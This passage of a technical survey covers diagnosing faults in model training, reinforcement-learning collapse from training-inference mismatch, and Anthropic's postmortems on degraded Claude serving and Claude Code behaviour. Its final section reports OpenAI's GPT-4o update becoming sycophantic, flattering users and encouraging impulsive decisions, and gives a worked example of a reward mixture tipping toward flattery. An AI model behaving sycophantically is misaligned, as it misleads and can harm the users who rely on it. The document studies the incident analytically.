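The classifiers had partly learned to recognise programs instead of faults. From the same measurements, a classifier could identify the program 62% of the time, compared with under 3% by guessing. In a harder test with six fault types, Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, which removed any link between a run's behaviour and its fault. Accuracy within known programs dropped only from 0.47 to 0.41. If most faulty runs of a program have the same kind of fault, recognising the program is nearly enough to predict the fault type.

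Adding more measurements sometimes made detection worse. One task was to detect runs whose training and validation accuracy differed by at least ten percentage points. Adding optimizer and activation statistics improved detection on known programs but reduced it on unseen ones, probably because typical activation sizes vary between programs.

Detecting numerical instability worked much better on unseen programs. The chance that an unstable run got a higher risk score than a stable one was 0.918 after one pass through the data, and 0.977 with added measurements of the loss's curvature. But Jahan counted a run as unstable if its loss exceeded one million, and 96% of the unstable runs had already done so during that first pass. The classifier was therefore mostly recognising failures that had already happened, and a simple limit on the loss would have caught nearly all of them.

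Deep4ge's score of 0.465 on unseen programs is hard to compare with DynFault's 0.279. Deep4ge includes faults in initial weights, which are easy to recognise and absent from DynFault. Deep4ge's classifier also used whole runs, whereas DynFault's used only the first five passes. Neither collection contains transformers, so they are little help to someone training a language model.

### Correct code with a badly chosen component

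All these methods have difficulty detecting a component that works as written but was a poor choice. TrainCheck can verify that the optimizer updates the weights, but no invariant specifies how large a good update is. The study of 88 errors included bad design choices, such as excessive dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), but Jiang, Zhou and colleagues excluded such settings from TrainCheck's scope. TTrace would pass a split model with a harmful learning rate, because the trusted program uses the same rate.

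When HybridNorm diverged at 3 billion parameters, a comparison with a one-GPU version would have found nothing wrong if the program placed the normalisation layers where the recipe specified. SOAP's divergence at 8 billion parameters likewise came from a default that the code implemented correctly. Such choices have no reference answer, so they can only be checked against the results of other training runs.

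Learned classifiers only appear to avoid this problem. Deep4ge labels a changed learning rate or optimizer as a fault, but the label means only that someone changed the original program and its accuracy shifted. Jahan checked that the originals ran and trained, but did not check whether their settings were right.

Ruling out bugs still helps with diagnosis. If the layers' outputs match those of a trusted implementation and the usual invariants hold, an engineer has more reason to spend computing time on the learning rate or the normalisation. These tests do not cover faults in the software that later serves the model, or mismatches between the training and text-generation engines in reinforcement learning.

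### What earlier detection could have saved

BLOOM's figures give a rough idea of the cost of a silent error. Taking three and a half months as 105 days, the 10 days before the discovery used

$$384 \times 24 \times 10 = 92{,}160 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

out of 967,680 for the whole run, or about 9.5%. This is an upper bound on the training that earlier detection could have saved, because it assumes that all the work from those days was lost. The developers merged the drifted weights, so they presumably kept much of it. Any GPU time lost during the repair would come on top, but the published accounts don't say whether the machines stood idle.

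If TrainCheck slowed the whole run by 2%, it would use about 19,400 GPU-hours, or 21% of that upper bound. Checking from start to finish would then save more GPU-hours than it used only if more than about one run in five had an error this wasteful, or two in five if half of the work could be rescued. The overhead might be higher, because TrainCheck can't analyse code that PyTorch has compiled for speed, and a team that turned compilation off to run the checks would lose that speed.

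Checking only at the start of a run uses far less compute. With the same 2% overhead, TrainCheck would use about 184 GPU-hours on the first day of a run like BLOOM's, or 0.2% of the upper bound, and a TTrace test on eight GPUs uses about 0.12 GPU-hours. Both could be repeated after every software update. A first-day check would probably have caught BLOOM's error, since clipping tends to be active early in training, but it would miss a GPU that became faulty in the second month. For faults like that, a team could compare the duplicated LayerNorm weights once an hour for the rest of the run. These weights make up less than 0.1% of a typical transformer, so comparing them would take little compute. Hourly comparisons would limit the training at risk from this particular error to about 384 GPU-hours.

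## Isolating the cause of collapse in reinforcement learning

The LayerNorm copies in BLOOM should have been equal, so comparing them would have exposed the bug. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, two programs with the same weights should give every token the same probability. In most systems the probabilities differ slightly, which is one possible reason why a run *collapses*, meaning its scores fall sharply and may never recover.

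### How a model learns from its own answers

*Reinforcement learning* trains a model on scores for its own output. On mathematics problems, one step typically goes like this:

1. The model samples a group of answers to each problem, for example eight.
2. A program scores each answer, giving 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average score from each score. The difference is the answer's *advantage* $A$.
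4. The optimizer makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The simplest method, REINFORCE, averages $A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the sampled answers and moves the weights in that direction. Here $A$ is the advantage and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to answer $y$ for problem $x$.

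REINFORCE uses each batch of answers once. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) usually make several updates from one batch, so after the first update the answers come from a slightly older model. For each token they compute the ratio of its new probability to its old one,

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

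and maximise

$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big).$$

Clipping replaces a ratio outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the advantage is positive, the objective stops rising at $r_t = 1.2$, so there is no further gain from raising the probability of a token that is already 20% more likely. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops rising once the ratio falls to 0.8. GRPO computes the advantage from the group average, as in step 3, while PPO trains a second network to predict the score.

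### What made PPO work

People long credited PPO's success to clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with TRPO, the older method that PPO was meant to improve on. It identified nine details in the standard PPO code that the original PPO paper had barely described or left out, such as reward scaling, a special initialisation and a limit on the gradient's size.

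"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested all 16 combinations of four of PPO's extra implementation details on two simulated walking tasks, tuning the learning rate for each combination and using five seeds. Reward scaling, initialisation and learning-rate decay were all necessary for PPO's best results. The paper also tested PPO without the extra details and TRPO with them, and found that the details affected the final reward more than the choice of algorithm did.

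Clipping also didn't keep the ratios within its limits. Every ratio starts at 1, where clipping has no effect, so the first update is the same as it would be without clipping and can push ratios past the limits. In the experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded $1+\epsilon$.

### Why a collapse doesn't reveal its cause

When a language model's reward collapses, the learning rate may be too high, or the reward may favour the wrong behaviour. The samples may also be *stale*, because many systems save time by generating answers with old weights while the trainer continues to update the model. Numerical disagreement between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model is another possible cause. Collapse has still more possible causes in released products that mix several rewards.

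The usual signals don't distinguish between these causes. Gradients can grow with any of them, and answers get longer before some collapses but also when a model learns to reason in more steps. The remedies overlap too. A lower learning rate limits the damage from noisy gradients, stale samples and numerical disagreement, so we can't tell which was responsible just because a run recovers after the change.

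### Two engines with different probabilities

Generating answers takes most of the time in reinforcement learning, about 80% in one measurement cited by Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*. Most systems therefore generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine, such as FSDP. For a sampled token, the *training-inference mismatch* is

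$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

with the same weights in both engines. It should be zero. A value of 0.1 means that the training engine gives the token a probability about 10.5% higher.

The engines use different *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and these add numbers in different orders. In bfloat16, adding 0.003 to 1 twice gives 1 because each addition rounds back down, but adding the two 0.003s together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.008. A single kernel can also change the order in which it adds numbers when the batch size changes. Lower precision makes the differences larger, and some systems generate text with 8-bit numbers (FP8) for speed.

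Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of mismatch. Their router scores the experts for each token and picks the highest few, so a tiny difference between two close scores can send the token to a different expert. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the logits from the two engines. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small enough for bfloat16 rounding to explain them. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few differences were very large, and these grew as the engines chose different experts in more layers. Qiu, Yu and colleagues found that an FP8 router produced the most mismatch. A bfloat16 router reduced it, but a 32-bit router reduced it little further.

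A small mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can do harm because it biases every update. Suppose that at some point in an answer, every possible next token has the same advantage $a$, so there is nothing to learn. The average update to the logits is $a\,(q - p)$, where $q$ and $p$ are the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, so it is zero when the two agree. When they differ, the update moves the trainer towards the sampler if $a$ is positive and away from it if $a$ is negative. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) analyses this *drift*.

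### Removing one suspect with VeXact

Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, first showed that the mismatch is uneven across tokens. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average difference in log-probability between the training and inference engines was small, but for the worst tokens it reached nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability. In one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

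They then built VeXact, an inference engine that uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine and fixes the order of additions in every sum regardless of batch size. Its log-probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit, so $\delta_t$ is zero for every token. Fixing the order makes inference somewhat slower, but researchers get a reference run with no numerical disagreement between the two engines.

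The main test used REINFORCE, because clipping might have hidden the effect. Zhong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them used per token, on mathematics problems. With vLLM, the training reward rose until step 280, then fell from 0.574 to 0.255. The reward on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact and the same settings, training stayed stable, and the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME reward 0.534.

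This is strong evidence about cause because the researchers changed only the suspected factor, as in the precision tests on the output layer. It shows that this recipe collapsed with the mismatch and not without it, but not that the mismatch would cause a collapse at every learning rate. A lower rate might also have kept the vLLM run from collapsing. The large model was also tested with only one seed. Zhong and colleagues repeated their GRPO comparison with three seeds, another model family and another dataset, and VeXact was more stable each time, but all the training tasks were mathematical.

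### Why the usual divergence measures missed the onset

GRPO's ratio uses the old probability of each token, which engineers can get in two ways. With *recomputation*, the training engine calculates it again. With *bypass*, the trainer uses the probability the inference engine recorded during sampling. Both methods give the same value if there is no mismatch between the two engines.

Zhong and colleagues trained the 1.7B model in three setups. With VeXact, the training reward stayed at about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 but didn't reach zero.

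To detect such problems, engineers often track two estimates of how far the model's probabilities have moved:

$$K_1 = -\log r_t, \qquad K_3 = (r_t - 1) - \log r_t$$

With recomputation, both averages stayed nearly flat for about 700 steps while the reward was already falling. One reason is that recomputation puts the training engine's probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the ratio doesn't directly measure the sampler. The averages also hide changes because positive and negative values of $K_1$ cancel, and $K_3$ is tiny for small changes (0.005 for a ratio of 1.1).

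Zhong and colleagues found the problem by separating tokens with positive and negative advantages and calculating $-(r_t - 1)A$, the amount by which each token's ratio changes the loss. With an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.1 changes the loss by 0.1 in magnitude, about 20 times the value of $K_3$. With VeXact, the result was the same whichever engine supplied the old probability. With vLLM and recomputation, the values shifted more for tokens with negative advantages than for those with positive advantages. The updates were therefore biased before the averages showed anything unusual.

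Bypass uses the sampler's probability in the ratio, but the gradient still comes from the training engine. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the optimizer then improves the trainer's probabilities without improving the sampler's. In a ten-step test, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage with the ordinary engine, and none did with VeXact. A result of exactly zero is surprising because tokens share weights and an update for one normally affects others, so the test is worth repeating.

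Li and colleagues also found that measuring divergence on text from an old sampler can hide a collapse. In two of three runs with stale samples, a 1.7B model began to produce very short answers, and its accuracy fell below its starting level. Its divergence from a healthy model looked normal on the old sampler's text because that text rarely contained the tokens that the collapsed model favoured. The change was obvious in the collapsed model's own answers, where about 90% of the divergence from the original model came from tokens to which the original model had given a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14% before the collapses.

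### Corrections that reweight the samples

*Importance sampling* corrects for the wrong sampler by multiplying each gradient by $\pi_{\text{train}}/\pi_{\text{infer}}$, so tokens that the inference engine produces too often count less. Weighting whole answers this way removes the bias, but an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If $\delta_t$ were 0.01 for each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and that answer would dominate the batch. Separate weights for each token vary less, but they don't correct for the earlier tokens, which also came from the wrong sampler.

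Most systems limit the weights as well. *Truncation* replaces any weight above a cap with the cap, while *masking* drops the token or answer. With a cap of 2, a weight of 3 becomes 2 under truncation and 0 under masking.

With VeXact, researchers can check how closely a corrected run matches one without mismatch. Zhong and colleagues came closest to the exact run by truncating token weights at 2 and rejecting whole answers with too much accumulated disagreement. Rejection worked better when based on the mismatch than on the PPO ratio, which also includes the effect of the model's learning. They took both thresholds from earlier work and tested them on one small model, which is a narrow basis for recommending them elsewhere.

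Other tests support token-level truncation more than masking, though not consistently. With FP8 sampling, Qiu, Yu and colleagues found that truncation at 2 kept an 8B model close to its bfloat16 baseline, while accuracy fell noticeably without it. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that token-level truncation was the only correction of this kind that prevented collapse, while token-level masking failed in the same setting. Yu and colleagues, however, got better results from masking on two of three mixture-of-experts models.

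Yu and colleagues also object that a fixed cap treats tokens unequally. If $p_t$ is the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the engines in log-odds, the weight is

$$k_t = p_t + (1 - p_t)\, e^{\varepsilon_t}.$$

With $e^{\varepsilon_t} = 3$, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.2, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 2.8. A cap of 2 would reduce only the second weight, although the mismatch between the engines is the same for both tokens. The *calibrated* method of Yu and colleagues limits $e^{\varepsilon_t}$ instead, so the cap on the weight depends on the token's probability. The table shows average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks, over three seeds.

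| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| FP16 precision | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Truncation at a fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Masking (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| Calibrated truncation | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

The calibrated method scored highest on all three models, but its lead over the next best method was less than a point, and the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 2.5 points. These corrections are also empirically tuned components. On the first model, lowering the fixed cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced accuracy to 8.88%, far below the model's 28.93% before reinforcement learning. The calibrated method needs a small constant to keep rounding in the stored log-probabilities from affecting it. Without that constant, it scored 29.02%, lower than with no correction.

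### Whether precision or the learning rate is to blame

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that the root cause is bfloat16. They propose using FP16 (float16) instead, the format that the BLOOM team had abandoned for bfloat16. FP16 has three more bits for precision, which makes it eight times finer, and three fewer for range. Very small gradients can round to zero because of the narrower range, but standard software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor and later dividing the gradients by the same factor. Qi and colleagues add that pre-training has already settled the range of the weights and activations.

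In these tests, FP16 reduced the mismatch and made training more stable than bfloat16 did, across several algorithms and model families and in two codebases. Without further training, a 1.5B model scored about the same on benchmarks in either format, so the gain probably doesn't come from FP16 itself producing better answers.

Qi and colleagues prefer this to importance sampling partly because existing corrections need an extra forward pass through the model. They estimate that this pass adds 25% to the computation needed for training, but it adds a third if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, as they assume. Importance sampling also adjusts the model for the training engine, although the inference engine generates the answers users get.

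Zhang and colleagues instead treat the mismatch as part of an optimization problem. Their 4B model, trained with a learning rate of 0.000001, collapsed around step 300, and the mismatch and gradient norm rose as training deteriorated. At a tenth of that rate, the mismatch stayed low for much longer. They suggest that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where the network amplifies rounding errors.

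To prevent collapse, they keep the initial learning rate until answers have become much longer, then halve it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. In their runs, the average answer length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. They set the interval to 1.8 times the step number of the jump. On the 4B model, the jump came near step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps prevented collapse, while 250 only delayed it. On the 8B model, the jump came at step 90 and the best interval was 160 steps. Two models from one family provide little evidence for the factor of 1.8.

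Training with FP16 collapsed much as before until the learning-rate schedule was added. This contradicts any general claim that FP16 is enough to prevent collapse. The mismatch could still be the cause, because FP16 reduces rounding errors without removing them.

### Separating mismatch from stale samples

Li and colleagues separate numerical disagreement from the effect of stale samples. They run the training engine once more with the sampler's old weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and split the total difference for each token:

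$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}}{q}}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

In the experiments, 0.6B and 1.7B models trained for 40 steps on arithmetic puzzles. With an FP8 sampler, the mismatch stayed at about 0.02 per token. When the sampler kept its initial weights for all 40 steps, the lag grew by two orders of magnitude. The paper attributes this growth to feedback, in which a biased update increases the lag and the larger lag biases the next update.

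The table shows the 0.6B model's test accuracy in percent. Accuracy started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% with a fresh bfloat16 sampler. *Score centering* subtracts the drift from the update.

| Correction | FP8 sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

An engineer who had tested score centering only on FP8 sampling would have thought the problem was solved. Importance sampling can also fail when samples are stale. On the 1.7B model, it failed at step 11, when a few heavily weighted tokens had reduced the effective batch size by more than half. Copying the current model weights to the sampler at that point restored the effective batch size. Combined with centering and clipping, this kept all three runs from collapsing.

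### Which claims conflict and how to test them

Much of the disagreement over the root cause disappears if a collapse requires both biased gradients and updates large enough for the bias to build up. Either removing the mismatch, as Zhong and colleagues did, or shrinking the updates, as Zhang and colleagues did, could then prevent a collapse. The results on expert routing also fit this explanation. Yu and colleagues gained less than 0.3 points from using FP16, possibly because it cannot guarantee that two engines pick the same experts.

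The findings differ on whether the mismatch grows during training. Li and colleagues found that it stayed roughly constant. Qiu, Yu and colleagues found the same in a dense model, but it rose in their mixture-of-experts model. Zhang and colleagues found growth in dense models, but they summed log-probabilities over whole answers, so their measure rises with answer length even if the error per token stays the same. Longer answers can't fully explain the growth, though, because the answers lengthened about 200 steps before the mismatch rose sharply. Li and colleagues used short runs and answers of at most 377 tokens, so they might have missed later growth.

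Saved checkpoints from the 4B run could show which explanation is right without any new training. Engineers would run one fixed set of answers through both engines at each checkpoint and record the mismatch per token. If the mismatch rises on these fixed answers, the weights have become more sensitive to rounding, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. If it rises only on newly generated answers, the change in the text caused it.

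Testing whether the mismatch causes the collapse would require repeating the 4B run with VeXact at the original learning rate, alongside bfloat16 and FP16 runs, with several seeds each. The run already used FSDP, the training engine that VeXact matches, and updated the weights once per batch, so stale samples would not confound the result. If the VeXact runs also collapsed near step 300, the mismatch would be a symptom, and the learning rate would be the better target for a fix. If only the VeXact runs survived, the mismatch would be necessary for the collapse, and FP16 would have failed because it left too much mismatch. Further runs at the lower learning rate should last ten times as many steps, because in shorter runs a postponed collapse would look like a prevented one.

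## Tracing a drop in quality in a deployed model

Two engines can produce different results during reinforcement learning even when they use the same weights. Similar faults can appear after release, when a model that passed its tests starts to give worse answers although nobody has changed its weights. Other software prepares the model's input, runs the network and picks each word of the answer, and developers also tune that software by trial and error.

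### From trained weights to an answer

Claude Code is a programming tool from the company Anthropic that lets its Claude models read files, edit them and run commands. A request to it passes through several stages:

1. The tool adds a *system prompt*, which is a set of standing instructions, and as much of the earlier conversation as its designers decided to keep.
2. It sends a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much the model writes for itself before it answers.
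3. A router picks a server.
4. The server runs the network, using low precision and other numerical shortcuts to save time.
5. A sampler chooses the next token from the probabilities, and the server repeats steps 4 and 5 until the answer is complete.

The sampler has its own settings. *Temperature* divides the logits before softmax, so low values favour the most likely tokens, and by convention zero means always taking the top one. *Top-p sampling* keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and $p$ is 0.95, the sampler chooses among the first three. If a fault removes the first token, the sampler picks a worse one, however good the weights are.

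### Three serving bugs in August and September 2025

Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, and Anthropic started investigating late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs.

| Bug | Start | Models affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from September 4 |
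| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on September 2 |
| Faulty token selection | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollback on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing bug sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers gave worse answers.

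About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted. Even a rate of 0.8% can affect many users, because someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

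The corruption bug came from a speed optimisation on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer. This symptom is easy to recognise, and engineers rolled the change back after eight days.

The third bug went back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the sampler on TPUs sometimes lost the most probable token at temperature zero and added a workaround. The token was lost because the model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. With this difference in precision, two parts of the program could rank different tokens highest.

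In August, engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in *approximate top-k*, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method should make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but at certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually reproduced it on TPUs with a short program that ran correctly on CPUs, which is good evidence that the operation itself was at fault on TPUs. The evidence that the bug affected particular models is weaker outside Haiku 3.5. Complaints about Opus 3 were compatible with the bug, and engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there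 anyway. They also found that the exact method was no longer much slower, and switched to it.

The public explanation changed during the investigation. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, listed two resolved bugs, one affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On September 12, it added Opus 3. The log gave September 4 as the end of the routing bug, but according to the postmortem, the fix didn't reach all of Anthropic's own platform until September 16.

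### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose a 500-question benchmark normally gives 80% accuracy, and misrouting lowers it to 70% for the affected requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the score falls by 0.08 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 1.6 points, which is still less than the benchmark's standard error of 1.8 points. Repeating the benchmark would reduce the noise, but only a test that sends its questions through the production router could detect this fault. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

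Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, so they had few failing examples to study. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, the engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The faults in the next episode were in the products built on the serving software, which was working correctly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identifies three causes.

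| Change | Active | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, by mistake | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Shorter answers |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort because some users had complained that Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The tests correctly showed a loss in quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the lower default until the company reversed the change.

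The second change contained a bug. Servers keep a recently processed conversation in a *cache* so they don't have to reprocess it at each turn. After an hour without activity the saved copy is gone, so engineers decided to delete the model's old reasoning at that point so that reloading the conversation would take less computation. The code was supposed to do this once, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued working without a record of why it had made earlier edits, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. The deletions also repeatedly caused cache misses, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits sooner.

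The bug passed human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, on message queuing, ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Engineers later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This test covered only one known bug, so it doesn't show how often such a reviewer would find other bugs or raise false alarms.

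The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final response. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Anthropic doesn't report a noise floor or how many lines and evaluations the engineers tried, so the drop could be due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely. Reverting a line of text is easy, so it was reasonable to act on this evidence even if it was weak.

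The timing of the changes explains some of the confusion. Low effort and deleted reasoning overlapped from March 26 to April 7. Someone who raised the effort by hand then would still have had the model's earlier reasoning deleted in resumed sessions, and might have concluded that effort made no difference. The word limits came six days after the caching fix, so for people who had updated the program, they overlapped with neither of the other changes. But a new drop in quality so soon afterwards could easily have made users think the earlier fixes had failed.

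### What users' own measurements got right and wrong

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), the most detailed outside analysis, covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions from January 30 to April 1. benvanik posted the text, and TechRadar attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at AMD. File reads per edit fell from 6.6 before mid-February to 2.0 after March 8, and the share of edits to files that the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These counts of recorded actions documented a real change in behaviour weeks before Anthropic published the causes.

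The analysis was less successful at identifying the cause. It attributed the drop to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users, because that change rolled out from March 5 to March 12 and complaints had begun on March 8. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display. If so, the analysis identified the wrong change, though it had the right week, since the default effort had dropped only days earlier.

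But the three official causes don't fit the dates well either. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 3.2 in the week of February 23, before any of them occurred. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the reported symptoms align closely with the three causes. That may be true of the kinds of symptom, but not of when they started.

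The February decline has at least three possible explanations. Opus 4.6 was released that month, and the new model may read fewer files than its predecessor. It also came with *adaptive thinking*, in which the model sets how much it reasons at each turn, and Cherny names this as one change that would have affected reasoning depth. Finally, the user began running more sessions at once, with one to three in February and five to ten or more, across ten projects, in early March, but this increase came too late to explain the first part of the decline.

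Cherny later gave some support to the second explanation. After reading five transcripts from a dissatisfied user, Cherny reported that the effort had been high throughout. The turns in which the model invented details, such as a version number, contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. This would be a fourth cause, but five transcripts are a small sample, and the post doesn't say how many correct turns also had no reasoning. Users could turn adaptive thinking off at the time, so they could have tested this by running the same tasks with it on and off.

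Many users suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The session analysis also suggested that reasoning depended on server load, but its figures are poor evidence for this. After March 8, estimated reasoning was 18% lower outside working hours than during them, the opposite of the expected pattern, and the highest hourly value came from only 13 samples. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, quotes the company as saying that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the problems had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true. The first two changes were meant to save time or tokens, but nothing published shows how far cost influenced them.

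Other measurements failed for simpler reasons. A group called BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its accuracy test. According to BeInCrypto, the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft gave the scores on the six shared tasks as 87.6% and 85.4%, which suggests that most of the apparent drop came from the 24 new tasks. The figures from the security company Veracode that Nolan cites as a sign of decline compare different models, which introduced security flaws in 50% to 52% of tasks, and do not track one product over time.

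A tracker that runs the same kind of test daily avoids these errors if it runs long enough. qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* pointed to one that had found a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. With 50 independent tasks a day and a success rate near one half, the standard error of a day's score is 7 points, so day-to-day changes in the score are weak evidence of a change in quality. Over a month's 1,500 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.3 points, so a 4-point drop between two months is detectable. Such a tracker can detect a change in quality, but engineers still have to find out which part of the system caused it.

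### Changes in reward signals

A developer's update can also replace the weights. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the most detailed account.

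OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with a weighted mixture of rewards. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how a mixture can tip. Let $w$ be the weight on user ratings:

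$$R = (1-w)\, r_{\text{main}} + w\, r_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of $w = 0.2$ on ratings, the honest answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.66, but raising $w$ to 0.3 puts the flattering one ahead, 0.69 to 0.68. Training then favours flattery, although neither reward has changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

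Before release, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to release the model. The user trial was also a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward used. If people rate flattery highly, both the training and the trial will favour it.

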